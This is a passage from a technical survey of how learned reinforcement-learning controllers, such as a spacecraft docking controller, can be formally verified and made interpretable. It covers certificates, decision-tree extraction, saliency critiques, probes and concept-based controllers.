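Marzari and colleagues object that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since a learned certificate is another neural network that someone has to verify. The docking study partly supports this objection, since 24 of 25 attempts to produce a certificate without filters failed. But verifying a certificate is easier in one respect, because the verifier has to analyse only one step, however long the run. Researchers were able to use certificates to prove arrival for the docking controller after every attempt to follow its runs had failed.

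The complete certificate proofs described here have no time limit, but they cover plants with at most six state variables. The reachability tool CORA verified a quadrotor with 12, though only for 50 decisions. Mitsch writes that over-approximation limits finite-time methods to seconds in practice, too short for a flight of several hours. This estimate is too pessimistic for simple plants, since proofs for docking cover more than 850 one-second steps, but it fits most of the competition's benchmarks.

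Marzari and colleagues also point out that certificates add assumptions about the plant. Reachability analysis also needs a plant model, but a small modelling error has more time to cause harm when the proof has no time limit. In the one-variable example, suppose the true system is $x'=0.5x+w$, where $w$ is an unknown error. If $w$ is at most 0.04 in either direction, $V$ still falls by at least 0.01 per step outside the goal, and the guaranteed arrival time rises from 18 steps to 90. If $w$ can be 0.06, the state may settle at 0.12 and never arrive. The state stays safe in both cases, so a modelling error can invalidate the proof of arrival without affecting the proof of safety.

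Engineers can include such an error in the conditions if they know its size, but many certificates omit it. The docking proofs assume exact thrust. Ladner and colleagues report that in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark of the 2026 verification competition, a small ReLU network models even the quadrotor, trained to approximate the real equations of motion. A proof therefore applies to the real equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

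Mitsch proposes checking the model during operation with ModelPlex, a tool that converts a proof's assumptions into a monitor. The monitor compares those assumptions with live measurements, and the system switches to a fallback controller when they no longer match. For the docking deputy, the monitor could detect a thruster that delivers less force than the equations specify.

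## Replacing the network with a controller people can read

A certificate can prove that a docking controller reaches its target, but engineers can't learn from it why the controller brakes at one distance and not another. Some methods explain the network and leave it in place. Others replace it with a surrogate, a simpler controller such as a decision tree that imitates the network. A third group searches for a readable controller directly, without using a network.

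### Extraction step by step

A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the deputy is less than 5 m from the chief. Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. To extract a tree, engineers run the network in the simulator and record each state together with the network's action. A standard tree-fitting program then looks for tests that separate states with different actions.

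A tree fitted only to these records can fail in states the network never visits, and the tree's small errors can lead the system into those states. Engineers therefore let the tree control the system, record the states it reaches, and query the network for the action it would take in each. They add these states and actions to the data, fit a new tree and repeat, a procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues fitted about 40,000 surrogates to existing networks in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). On classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced better controllers than fitting surrogates only to the network's own runs.

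### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which concentrates on states where a wrong action is expensive. It uses two predictions of total future reward. $Q(s,a)$ applies if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the network afterwards, and $V(s)$ applies if it follows the network from the start. The weight of a state is the loss from the worst available action:

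$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current controller, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Add the visited states to the data, each with the network's action.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each state with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
4. Fit a tree to this training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. For networks that output action probabilities and have no $Q$, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead, so a state gets a large weight if the network almost never takes one of the actions there.

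Suppose the docking data contain 100 records of two states. In 90 of them, the deputy is far from the chief and the network coasts. Braking there would reduce future reward by 0.1 points. In the other 10, the deputy is close and moving fast, and the network brakes. Coasting there would reduce future reward by 10 points. A size limit forces the tree to use one leaf, and so one action, for both states.

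Without weights, the tree coasts, because that matches 90 of the 100 records. Its 10 mistakes lose 10 points each, or 100 in total. With weights, the far state counts for 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the close state for 10 × 10 = 100, so the close state makes up about 92 percent of the new training set. The tree now brakes, which matches only 10 of the original records but loses only 9 points. In a larger tree, the same weighting determines which distinctions get a test.

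On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. This advantage may not be general. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found no difference between the two methods on Pong for trees of equal size. The paper suggests that its use of a different kind of test, its limit on leaves instead of depth, or poor estimates of $Q$ could explain the disagreement.

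### Proofs about VIPER's trees

Bastani and colleagues verified three kinds of property. For one of them, they used a tree that plays Pong from seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image, and computed how far these numbers can change before the tree's action changes. This took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. On a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have become much faster since 2018, so the gap is probably smaller now. The result covers only single decisions, because nobody had equations of motion for the Atari game.

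The second tree, which has 31 nodes, plays a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Bastani and colleagues proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so by induction the controller never loses. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, which lets the general-purpose solver Z3 handle all 40 steps as one problem.

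The first attempt at this proof failed. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it, although the tree had scored perfectly in 50 trial runs. Bastani and colleagues examined this counterexample by hand and found a region where the tree took a clearly poor action. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the problem. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked, though that changes the game rather than the controller. Each proof then took less than 5 seconds.

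The third task was to balance a pole on a cart. A tree with one test and two leaves earned a perfect score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a linear approximation. Neither the network nor its tree achieved stability, which requires the pole and cart to settle at the target, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues then extracted another three-node tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, from a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion. They proved this tree stable in 3.9 seconds for starts within 0.03 of the target in every variable. Because this tree did not come from a reinforcement learning network, the proof does not show that extraction from such a network can produce a stable tree.

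### Mixtures of trees and sloped boundaries

An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, so it can only approximate a sloped boundary with a staircase. The docking speed limit, for instance, rises linearly with distance. For a deputy flying straight at the chief from up to 100 m away, a staircase that never exceeds the limit and never falls more than 0.01 m/s below it needs 21 steps. A single test of whether $v-0.002054\,d$ exceeds 0.2 checks the limit exactly.

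Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, combine several small trees with linear formulas that determine which tree to use. On the cart-pole task, their best mixture had two trees with no tests at all, so the whole controller is one rule:

$$\text{push right if}\quad 2.18\,x+7.22\,\dot x+20.64\,\theta+25.33\,\dot\theta>-1$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position and $\theta$ is the pole's angle. The mixture chose the same action as the network more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a VIPER tree six levels deep. In a lunar landing task, the best mixture scored over 260, the best VIPER tree about 215 and the network 191, so a surrogate can outperform the network it imitates. Adding trees slows verification. The ten-step cart-pole proof took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

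INTERPRETER, a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues, builds a decision tree that can test the difference between two variables, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. It then converts the tree into a short Python program. Programs made from 64-node trees matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games.

### Programs, formulas and rule lists

Programs can express more than trees, but searching for them is harder. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) first trains a network and then searches for a program that behaves similarly. On a car-racing task, the programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to new environments. The programming language limits what the search can find. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that a language without loops or temporal operators may produce a readable but suboptimal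 controller.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the network's outputs and penalises long formulas. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related search to obtain formulas for continuous settings such as transmission power in mobile networks. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) fitted formulas to a controller for financial hedging and found that they did not outperform the network in every respect.

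*BASIL* learns rule lists without a network to imitate. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, start with random lists, then repeatedly alter and recombine the best ones. A list's score is its average reward minus a penalty for each condition. Their MountainCar controller uses the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$. The first rule that applies determines the action:

1. If $v>0$, push right.
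2. If $0.30<x<0.60$ and $v>-0.07$, push left.
3. If $x>0.30$, push right.
4. If $x<0.60$, push left.
5. If $v>-0.03$, push right.
6. Otherwise, push left.

The last two lines never apply, because every position is either above 0.30 or below 0.60. The simulator also caps the car's speed at 0.07, so the controller does little more than push the car in the direction it is already moving. A reader can work this out in a few minutes, which would be impossible with a network's weights.

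The list scored −88.7, compared with −108.2 for a network trained alongside it. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, three rules scored −75.1 and the network −94.2. On cart-pole, one rule and the network both scored the maximum of 500. These figures come from individual runs, and the networks were not especially strong. For example, the network that Vasic and colleagues used for Acrobot scored −68.6.

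Language models can also write controllers. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had AI coding agents write, test and revise controllers for 13 simulated fluid-flow tasks. The agents could use no more simulation steps than reinforcement learning. Their best controllers outperformed the best network on eight tasks, matched it on two and did worse on three.

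One of them damps waves in a thin liquid film with five jets. For jet $j$, it computes the average $\mu$, slope $s$, curvature $\kappa$ and last value $\ell$ of the flow readings just upstream, relative to the normal flow. With rounded coefficients, the command before limiting and smoothing is

$$\sigma_j=\mu_j-0.585\,s_j+0.922\,\kappa_j-0.228\,\ell_j,\qquad a_j(t)=-0.348\cdot 0.95^{\,j}\,\sigma_j(t-11)+0.026$$

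The delay of 11 steps roughly matches the time a wave takes to travel from the sensors to where the jet acts on it. To adapt the controller to a film with ten jets, the agent kept the structure and changed four numbers, including the delay, which went from 11 to 8 steps. An engineer can review such a change line by line.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write Python controllers for six Atari games. In three of the games, the programs beat a network trained for 20 million steps, and in the other three they lost to it. In Pong, an early program moved the paddle to the ball's current height and scored −8. The language model then changed the target to the ball's predicted height five steps ahead and narrowed the tolerance, and the score rose to +18. These results are strong, but they come from simulation and do not prove that the controllers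 are safe.

### What a proof about the surrogate covers

Suppose a verifier proves that a decision tree for docking a spacecraft never breaks the speed limit. The proof applies if the tree flies the spacecraft, but if the original network flies it, someone must also bound the difference between the two. A fault found in the tree may also be absent from the network. In toy Pong, the network did not fail in the case that defeated its tree, though Bastani and colleagues note that it might have had other failures.

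Fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the network's action, is usually too weak a link. If the two controllers disagree with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. Without a disagreement, the two runs are identical, so the network's failure probability is at most

$$p_{\text{network}}\;\le\;p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon$$

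In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted trees with 97.9 percent fidelity for teams of simulated drones. That fidelity gives $\varepsilon$ = 0.021, so over 200 steps $H\varepsilon$ is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. The bound is useless, as they acknowledge, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping $H\varepsilon$ below 0.001 for a docking run of 450 steps would require fewer than one disagreement in 450,000 decisions.

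Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks as well. The model built from the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3 percent, and the networks collided in 0.2 percent of runs. The difference was larger for capturing all targets, at 43.8 percent in the model and 48.2 percent in the simulations. The simulations are useful statistical evidence about the networks, but that evidence does not depend on the trees.

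A stronger link requires a bound that holds in every state. An ordinary tree's output is constant within each leaf, so a network verifier can check whether the network's output stays within, say, 0.01 newtons of that constant. Engineers can then prove that the tree is safe even when its output is disturbed by up to that amount. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) notes that, for sufficiently smooth dynamics, the approximation error bounds how far a run under the approximation can drift from a run under the original controller. The drift can still be large, because small thrust errors add up over a long docking run. Controllers that choose from a list of actions pick either the same action or different ones, so there is no small difference to bound.

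Another option is to prove that the network stays within a verified control envelope. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) does this for a car by placing the envelope's safety checks after the network's outputs. Exact equivalence on every test does not prove equivalence in general. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves equivalence for an extracted controller over runs of any length, but states that extending the proof to the trained network requires assumptions that finite experiments cannot establish.

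Deploying the surrogate avoids the problem, but engineers then have to repeat the performance tests because the network's test results do not apply to its replacement.

### When a tree is too large to read

Following one decision is much easier than understanding a whole controller. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves, so if it were balanced, a decision would take about nine tests. A person could trace that path, but few could read all 385 leaves and spot a wrong one. Kohler and colleagues (2025) use the time a program takes to compute an action to measure how hard one decision is to follow, and the program's size to measure how hard the whole controller is to understand. They first rewrite every controller as step-by-step Python, because a single line such as "multiply by this matrix" can stand for thousands of operations.

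There is no agreed limit on how large a controller can be and still be readable. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) restricts its programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand. The drone trees have about 1,800 tests each, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. These extracts help auditors check known dangers, but auditors who read only them could miss a fault elsewhere in the tree. The table-based docking controllers are easy to verify, but they have several hundred million cells and are impossible to read.

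In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) shrink trees by removing rarely used branches, testing the controller after each cut. A lunar landing tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90 percent of the network's reward. It earned 52 percent when pruned to 121 leaves, but 78 percent when pruned to 32. Scores varied widely between runs, so part of this recovery may be due to chance. Ringer and Tokic caution that a larger tree with clearly named variables may be easier to understand than a smaller one, and that only studies with human readers can settle this.

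### Tasks that resist extraction

Ringer and Tokic compared unpruned trees of up to 1,024 leaves with the networks they imitated. The table shows six of their ten tasks.

| Task | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
| Lunar landing, continuous thrust | 236 | 262 |
| Swimmer (a simulated snake-like robot) | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 5,023 | 8,898 |
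| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The running and walking robots lose about half their reward. Each has six motors. A tree with 1,024 leaves can produce at most 1,024 combinations of motor commands, while a network can vary the commands continuously. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes VIPER as poorly suited to continuous control and to tasks with many inputs.

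The percentage of a network's reward that a tree earns also depends on how good the network is. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a half-cheetah robot earned a reward of 4,014, or 96 percent of its network's 4,189, but needed 9,757 nodes. Ringer and Tokic's tree earned a higher reward but only 56 percent of its network's, because that network was much stronger. The simulator versions may differ, so the comparison is rough.

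Controllers written by language models do not clearly solve this problem. For robots, Ahmed and colleagues have the model define readable quantities, such as body posture, and then fit a matrix that converts them into motor commands. Their HalfCheetah controller ran 213 m in 1,000 steps and earned a reward of 3,959. Their Walker2d controller moved only about 3 m but still earned 1,389, because the reward includes points for staying upright.

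Controllers that work from camera images are also hard to make readable, because a test on the brightness of one pixel means little to a reader. The Atari trees and programs all got the positions of objects from other software. If that software gives the wrong position for the ball, the controller can act wrongly even when every proof about its rules is correct.

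## Explaining what the trained network responds to

When the network flies the spacecraft, engineers can examine it directly instead of relying on a surrogate. If the docking controller brakes 5 m from the chief, they might ask which of the four state variables caused the braking, what change would have prevented it, or what the network computed between its inputs and its output. Each question needs a different method, and an answer can be plausible but wrong.

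### Which inputs drove an action

The simplest method is to compute the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit of change in each input. Suppose the thrust $F_x$ changes by −0.03 newtons per metre of $x$ and by −0.4 newtons per metre per second of $\dot x$. The units differ, so engineers have to scale each number by the typical range of its input before comparing them. With ranges of 5 m and 0.2 m/s, position accounts for 0.15 newtons and velocity for 0.08.

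A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the deputy is so fast that the controller brakes with the full 1 newton, the controller would still apply 1 newton if the deputy were slightly slower. The gradient for speed is then zero, even though speed is the reason for the braking.

Shapley values handle larger changes by comparing the actual inputs with a baseline. A program switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. Suppose the controller coasts at a baseline of 50 m and 0.1 m/s, and brakes with 0.3 newtons at the actual inputs of 5 m and 0.19 m/s. Changing only the distance produces 0.1 newtons of braking, and changing only the speed produces none. If the distance changes first, it accounts for 0.1 newtons and the speed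 for the other 0.2. If the speed changes first, the distance accounts for all 0.3. The averages are 0.2 newtons for distance and 0.1 for speed.

The values depend on the baseline. Calculating them exactly requires the output for every combination of baseline and actual inputs. The docking task has 16 combinations, and the number doubles with each additional input, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations when there are many inputs.

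For controllers that work from images, researchers usually show the importance of each pixel in a heatmap called a saliency map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to compute one: by taking gradients, by altering parts of the image and measuring the effect, or by passing the output score backwards through the layers and dividing it among the inputs.

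*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticizes saliency maps for explaining a decision from the current state alone and ignoring causes such as a plan or a goal. The docking network's output depends only on the current state, but a saliency map cannot show the benefit of braking, which comes later in the run.

### Reading the gradients as feedback gains

Control engineers often use the feedback law $u=-Kx$, in which a matrix of gains $K$ converts the state into an action. A network has no single $K$, but near a chosen operating point $s^*$ it behaves approximately like one:

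$$F(s)\approx F(s^*)-K\,(s-s^*),\qquad K=-\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right|_{s^*}$$

For the docking network, $K$ has two rows, one for each thrust, and four columns for $x$, $y$, $\dot x$ and $\dot y$. Let the operating point be the deputy at rest at the chief with zero thrust, and suppose the first row is $(0.03,\;0,\;0.4,\;0)$. The position gain acts like a spring and the velocity gain like a damper. Without the weak orbital terms, the motion along $x$ is

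$$12\,\ddot x=-0.03\,x-0.4\,\dot x$$

The natural frequency is $\sqrt{0.03/12}=0.05$ radians per second, and the damping ratio is $0.4/(2\times12\times0.05)=0.33$. A ratio below 1 means the deputy overshoots. If it starts at rest 3 m from the chief, it swings about 1 m past the chief after a little over a minute. Tripling the velocity gain to 1.2 would prevent the overshoot.

The zeros are also informative, because a large gain in the $y$ column would mean that a sideways offset changes the thrust along $x$, and there is little physical reason for it to do so. Repeating the calculation at several distances shows how the braking behavior changes during the approach.

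In a ReLU network, the linear formula is exact until a neuron switches between active and inactive, and then the gains jump. Away from the target, the formula describes small deviations from a moving path, so it does not establish that the controller is stable there. If a cart-pole controller chooses only between left and right, its force has no useful gradient, but engineers can subtract one action's score from the other's and differentiate the result. The one-rule cart-pole controller that Vasic and colleagues extracted already has this form, and its weights are the gains.

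Engineers can also set the gains near the target in advance. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method, computes gains by balancing errors against control effort. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) adds a network to an LQR formula, and the combined controller's gains at the target are close to the LQR gains. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) makes the match exact by subtracting the network's linear part at the target. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) obtains the LQR gains around the target for some already trained networks by changing only the last layer.

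### Fitting one linear model to many runs

Gains describe the controller near one state. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, instead fits a linear model to whole runs. According to Koopman theory, a nonlinear system can be written as a linear one if its description includes enough functions of the state, in general infinitely many. Redman approximates this by combining the current state with several earlier ones into a longer vector $z$, and fits

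$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bu_t$$

to the states and actions from 100 runs at each stage of training. The largest eigenvalue of $A$, by magnitude, measures stability. Disturbances die out in the fitted model if it is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The rank of the matrix $[B,AB,A^2B,\dots]$ measures controllability, or in how many independent directions the actions can move $z$.

Redman trained 25 networks with each of two algorithms, PPO and A2C, on three tasks. On CartPole and LunarLander, networks that earned higher rewards had more stable and more controllable models. On Acrobot, stability fell as reward rose, because the task is to swing a hanging pendulum upwards. A stable model is therefore a good sign only if the task requires stability.

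On CartPole, the A2C networks' reward hardly changed during the first 1,000 training epochs, but stability and controllability improved towards the end of that period. Redman continued the training, and by epoch 1,600 the reward had risen sharply. Measuring stability and controllability could help engineers decide whether to continue a run that seems stuck, although this is only one case.

The same recorded data can fit more than one such model. For example, data from the loop $x'=x+u$ with $u=-0.5x$ fit $x'=x+u$ perfectly, but they also perfectly fit $x'=0.5x$, in which the action has no effect. The eigenvalue is 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. Random variation in the actions removes the ambiguity, but the fitted model still describes only the states that the runs visited, so an eigenvalue below 1 does not prove stability.

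### When a saliency map supports the wrong story

People often use saliency maps to argue that a network has learned a particular strategy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 such claims from 11 papers and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. It then tested three claims of its own on two Atari games.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at gaps. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the saliency on the gap changed, even though the gap was the same.

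In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps marked the displayed score as highly salient. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with false values in four ways. The network's reward fell by different amounts, while the saliency maps stayed almost the same. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the network used it. The group also tested the claim that enemies become more salient as they come closer, and their measurements showed no such relationship. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but do not establish explanations.

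Beylier and colleagues accept much of this criticism and propose five safeguards. They add up saliency over whole objects, compare networks trained under different conditions, measure behavior as well as saliency, track changes during training on a fixed set of inputs, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods. One test case is a simulated human body driven by muscles, which receives images and signals about its own posture. The analysis showed that the controller relied too heavily on redundant sensory channels. The behavioral test is the most direct answer to Atrey and colleagues, so the reply supports using saliency to supplement experiments.

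Other tests check whether a saliency method reflects the network at all. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applies two such tests to five methods. The first, a sanity check, replaces the learned weights with random ones. If the saliency map hardly changes, it depends more on the image than on what the network learned. The second, input degradation, removes the most salient parts of the image first. If the map is accurate, this should change the output faster than removing other parts.

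Blurred or masked images may be unlike any the network was trained on, so Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game and using the simulator to render the new image. A similar problem arises in tests of the original docking network, where changing $\dot x$ without also changing the speed input creates an impossible state.

### What would have changed the action

A counterfactual state is one close to the actual state in which the controller would choose a different action. Suppose the deputy is 5 m away and closing at 0.19 m/s, and the controller brakes. If the controller would coast when the closing speed is 0.17 m/s or below, the explanation is that it would not have braked had the deputy been closing 0.02 m/s slower. For small networks, a verifier can search for such a state or prove that none exists within a given range.

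A counterfactual trajectory shows what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. Engineers restart the simulator from the same state, force the controller to coast for ten seconds, and let it take over again. After ten seconds the deputy is 3.1 m away and still flying at 0.19 m/s, below the limit of 0.206 m/s. The limit never drops below 0.2 m/s, so the deputy could also coast all the way without exceeding it. The speed limit therefore didn't require the braking, and engineers should look for another cause, such as a reward for gentle arrival.

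Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make many random changes at once to a controller's actions during its runs, record the effect on total reward, and fit a simplified causal model. On a pendulum and a table-tennis robot, these models revealed biases and failure modes in the controllers.

### What the controller trades off, and when it matters

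Reward decomposition splits the prediction of future reward into one prediction for each term of the reward:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{progress}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{speeding}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{fuel}}(s,a)+\dots$$

Comparing these terms for two actions shows which part of the reward favours each. For example, the docking reward deducts 0.01 points per second for every metre per second above the limit. A deputy 50 m away and flying at 0.32 m/s is above the limit there of 0.303 m/s. If it coasts to the docking distance of 10 m, it takes 125 seconds and loses about 0.07 points in speeding penalties before discounting. If arriving earlier adds 0.10 points to the other terms, coasting still scores higher than braking. Engineers would see from the decomposition that the penalty is too small to make the controller brake.

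In algorithms such as PPO, however, one network predicts the reward and another chooses the actions. The decomposition explains only the predictions, which the controller may not follow exactly. The decomposition also cannot reveal a requirement that the designers left out of the reward.

Engineers with thousands of hours of recorded runs need to know which moments to watch. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) describe HIGHLIGHTS, which produces short video clips of a controller's most important moments, in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. One way to rank moments is by the difference in predicted reward between the best and worst actions, much as VIPER weights its training states. A docking summary would then show braking near the chief and skip most of the coasting. If a dangerous state is wrongly predicted to be harmless, the summary leaves it out.

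Behavior is easier to summarise when it repeats. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) found that a controller for the running robot HalfCheetah goes through similar postures in a nearly periodic order. An engineer could inspect one cycle in detail, then look for runs that deviate from it.

### What the network computes inside

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applies control theory to the neurons of a feedforward network. Around a given input, the matrix $B$ contains the sensitivity of every hidden neuron to the inputs, and $C$ contains the sensitivity of the outputs to the last hidden layer, with zeros for earlier layers. $W_C=BB^\top$ measures how easily the inputs excite each neuron, and $W_O=C^\top C$ measures how strongly each neuron directly affects the output. The square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_CW_O$, called Hankel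 singular values, rank the main paths from input to output.

These values contain less new information than they seem to, because the nonzero ones are the singular values of $CB$, the network's ordinary gradient matrix. Moon's smallest example has one input, one output and four hidden neurons with sensitivities of 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073. With a single input, the importance scores are proportional to the squares of these numbers, so the first neuron receives about 66 percent of the total, whatever its effect on the output. Moon tested the method only on toy networks, none of which was a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

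A probe tests whether a network's hidden activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers record the activations in many states and train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the information from them. For docking, the classifier might predict whether the deputy will exceed the speed limit in the next minute. The classifier may predict well because it computes the information itself, so researchers train a second probe on the raw inputs for comparison. They must also change the activations to find out whether the network uses the information.

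Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied these steps to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has no built-in model of the game. For each square, their probes predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, far better than probes on the raw board did. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, the predictions improved with each round of internal computation. The predicted routes also grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as in a search algorithm.

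Next, they added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the network take a longer route. At the last layer, this worked for the player's route in 98.8 percent of levels, compared with 27.8 percent for random vectors of similar size. For a box's route, it worked in 80.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for random vectors. The evidence for boxes is weaker at the first layer, where the rates were 56.2 and 31.5 percent.

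Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary in a similar Sokoban network. The network has 96 hidden channels, each a grid of activations matching the board, and they identified 59 of these as "path channels" that store future moves. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of solved puzzles by 57.6 percent, while erasing that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference. The group also strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, which let the network solve a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board after training only on 10 × 10 boards.

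### How far the game results carry over to control

Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well because the network's hidden layers have the same layout as the board, the moves are discrete, and the network performs several rounds of computation per move. The redesigned docking network has 40 neurons, no memory and no map, so there is little reason to expect a similar search inside it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the findings on Sokoban and chess as specific to their tasks and limited to a fixed horizon. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

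The standard of evidence carries over better. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist for identifying planning in such networks. It requires a probe to predict consequences several steps ahead and to beat a suitable baseline, so a probe that recovers only the docking controller's next thrust would fail.

Controllers with memory are a closer match to physical systems, because engineers can treat the memory as part of the closed loop's state. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) slightly disturbed such networks in mazes and video games and measured the disturbance's average growth rate. The disturbance grew in untrained networks but shrank in trained ones, whose memory returned to a repeating cycle. The researchers attribute the cycles partly to restarting the same task repeatedly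 without clearing the memory, a repetition that is absent when a spacecraft docks only once.

Changing activations can also alter how a robot moves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" in a robot model with 7 billion parameters. In simulation, activating the "fast" neurons moved the robot's hand 28 percent farther on average than activating the "slow" ones. The model had learned by imitating recorded robot movements, so the result does not show that controllers trained by reinforcement learning contain similar neurons.

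### Building the controller from concepts

Engineers can force a controller to use particular concepts instead of searching for concepts after training. A concept-based controller first converts the state into yes-or-no statements, such as "closer than 5 m" and "faster than 0.15 m/s", and then chooses its action using only those statements. Three exact concepts give only eight possible inputs, so an engineer can list the controller's entire behavior in a table.

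The difficulty is choosing the concepts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, select those that separate states requiring different actions. Their program measures how much two states differ by the largest gap between their predicted rewards $Q$ for any action. It then chooses a fixed number of concepts so that states with the same description differ as little as possible. If the largest remaining difference is $\epsilon$, the loss in total reward compared with the best controller is at most

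$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound is usually too loose to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, even $\epsilon=0.01$ permits a loss of 200 points, while a controller that earns one point per step can collect at most 100 discounted points.

The experimental results are more encouraging. On CartPole, the program chose among 12 thresholds on position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. Two concepts could earn no more than 38 percent of the maximum reward. Three concepts with 95 percent accuracy earned 77 percent, and the rest was lost because the description was so short.

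In the glucose task, a controller uses six numbers, including blood glucose, its trend and the insulin still active in the body, to choose an insulin dose every five simulated minutes. The selected concepts scored 44 percent higher than those from the best of three simpler selection methods. The percentage does not measure a clinical benefit, because the patients were simulated and Raman and colleagues based the scoring scale on the tested controllers' own results.

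People can also correct a wrong concept while the controller is running. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the reward by 7 percent, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30 percent. Someone has to notice the error in time, which is more realistic for an insulin dose every five minutes than for a cart that moves every 0.02 seconds.

### Turning an explanation into a test

An explanation of a controller is more useful if it makes a prediction that can fail. The feedback gains in the docking example imply that a deputy released 3 m from the chief will swing about 1 m past it, and one simulated run can refute that. If the deputy stops short, the linear formula does not hold over that distance.

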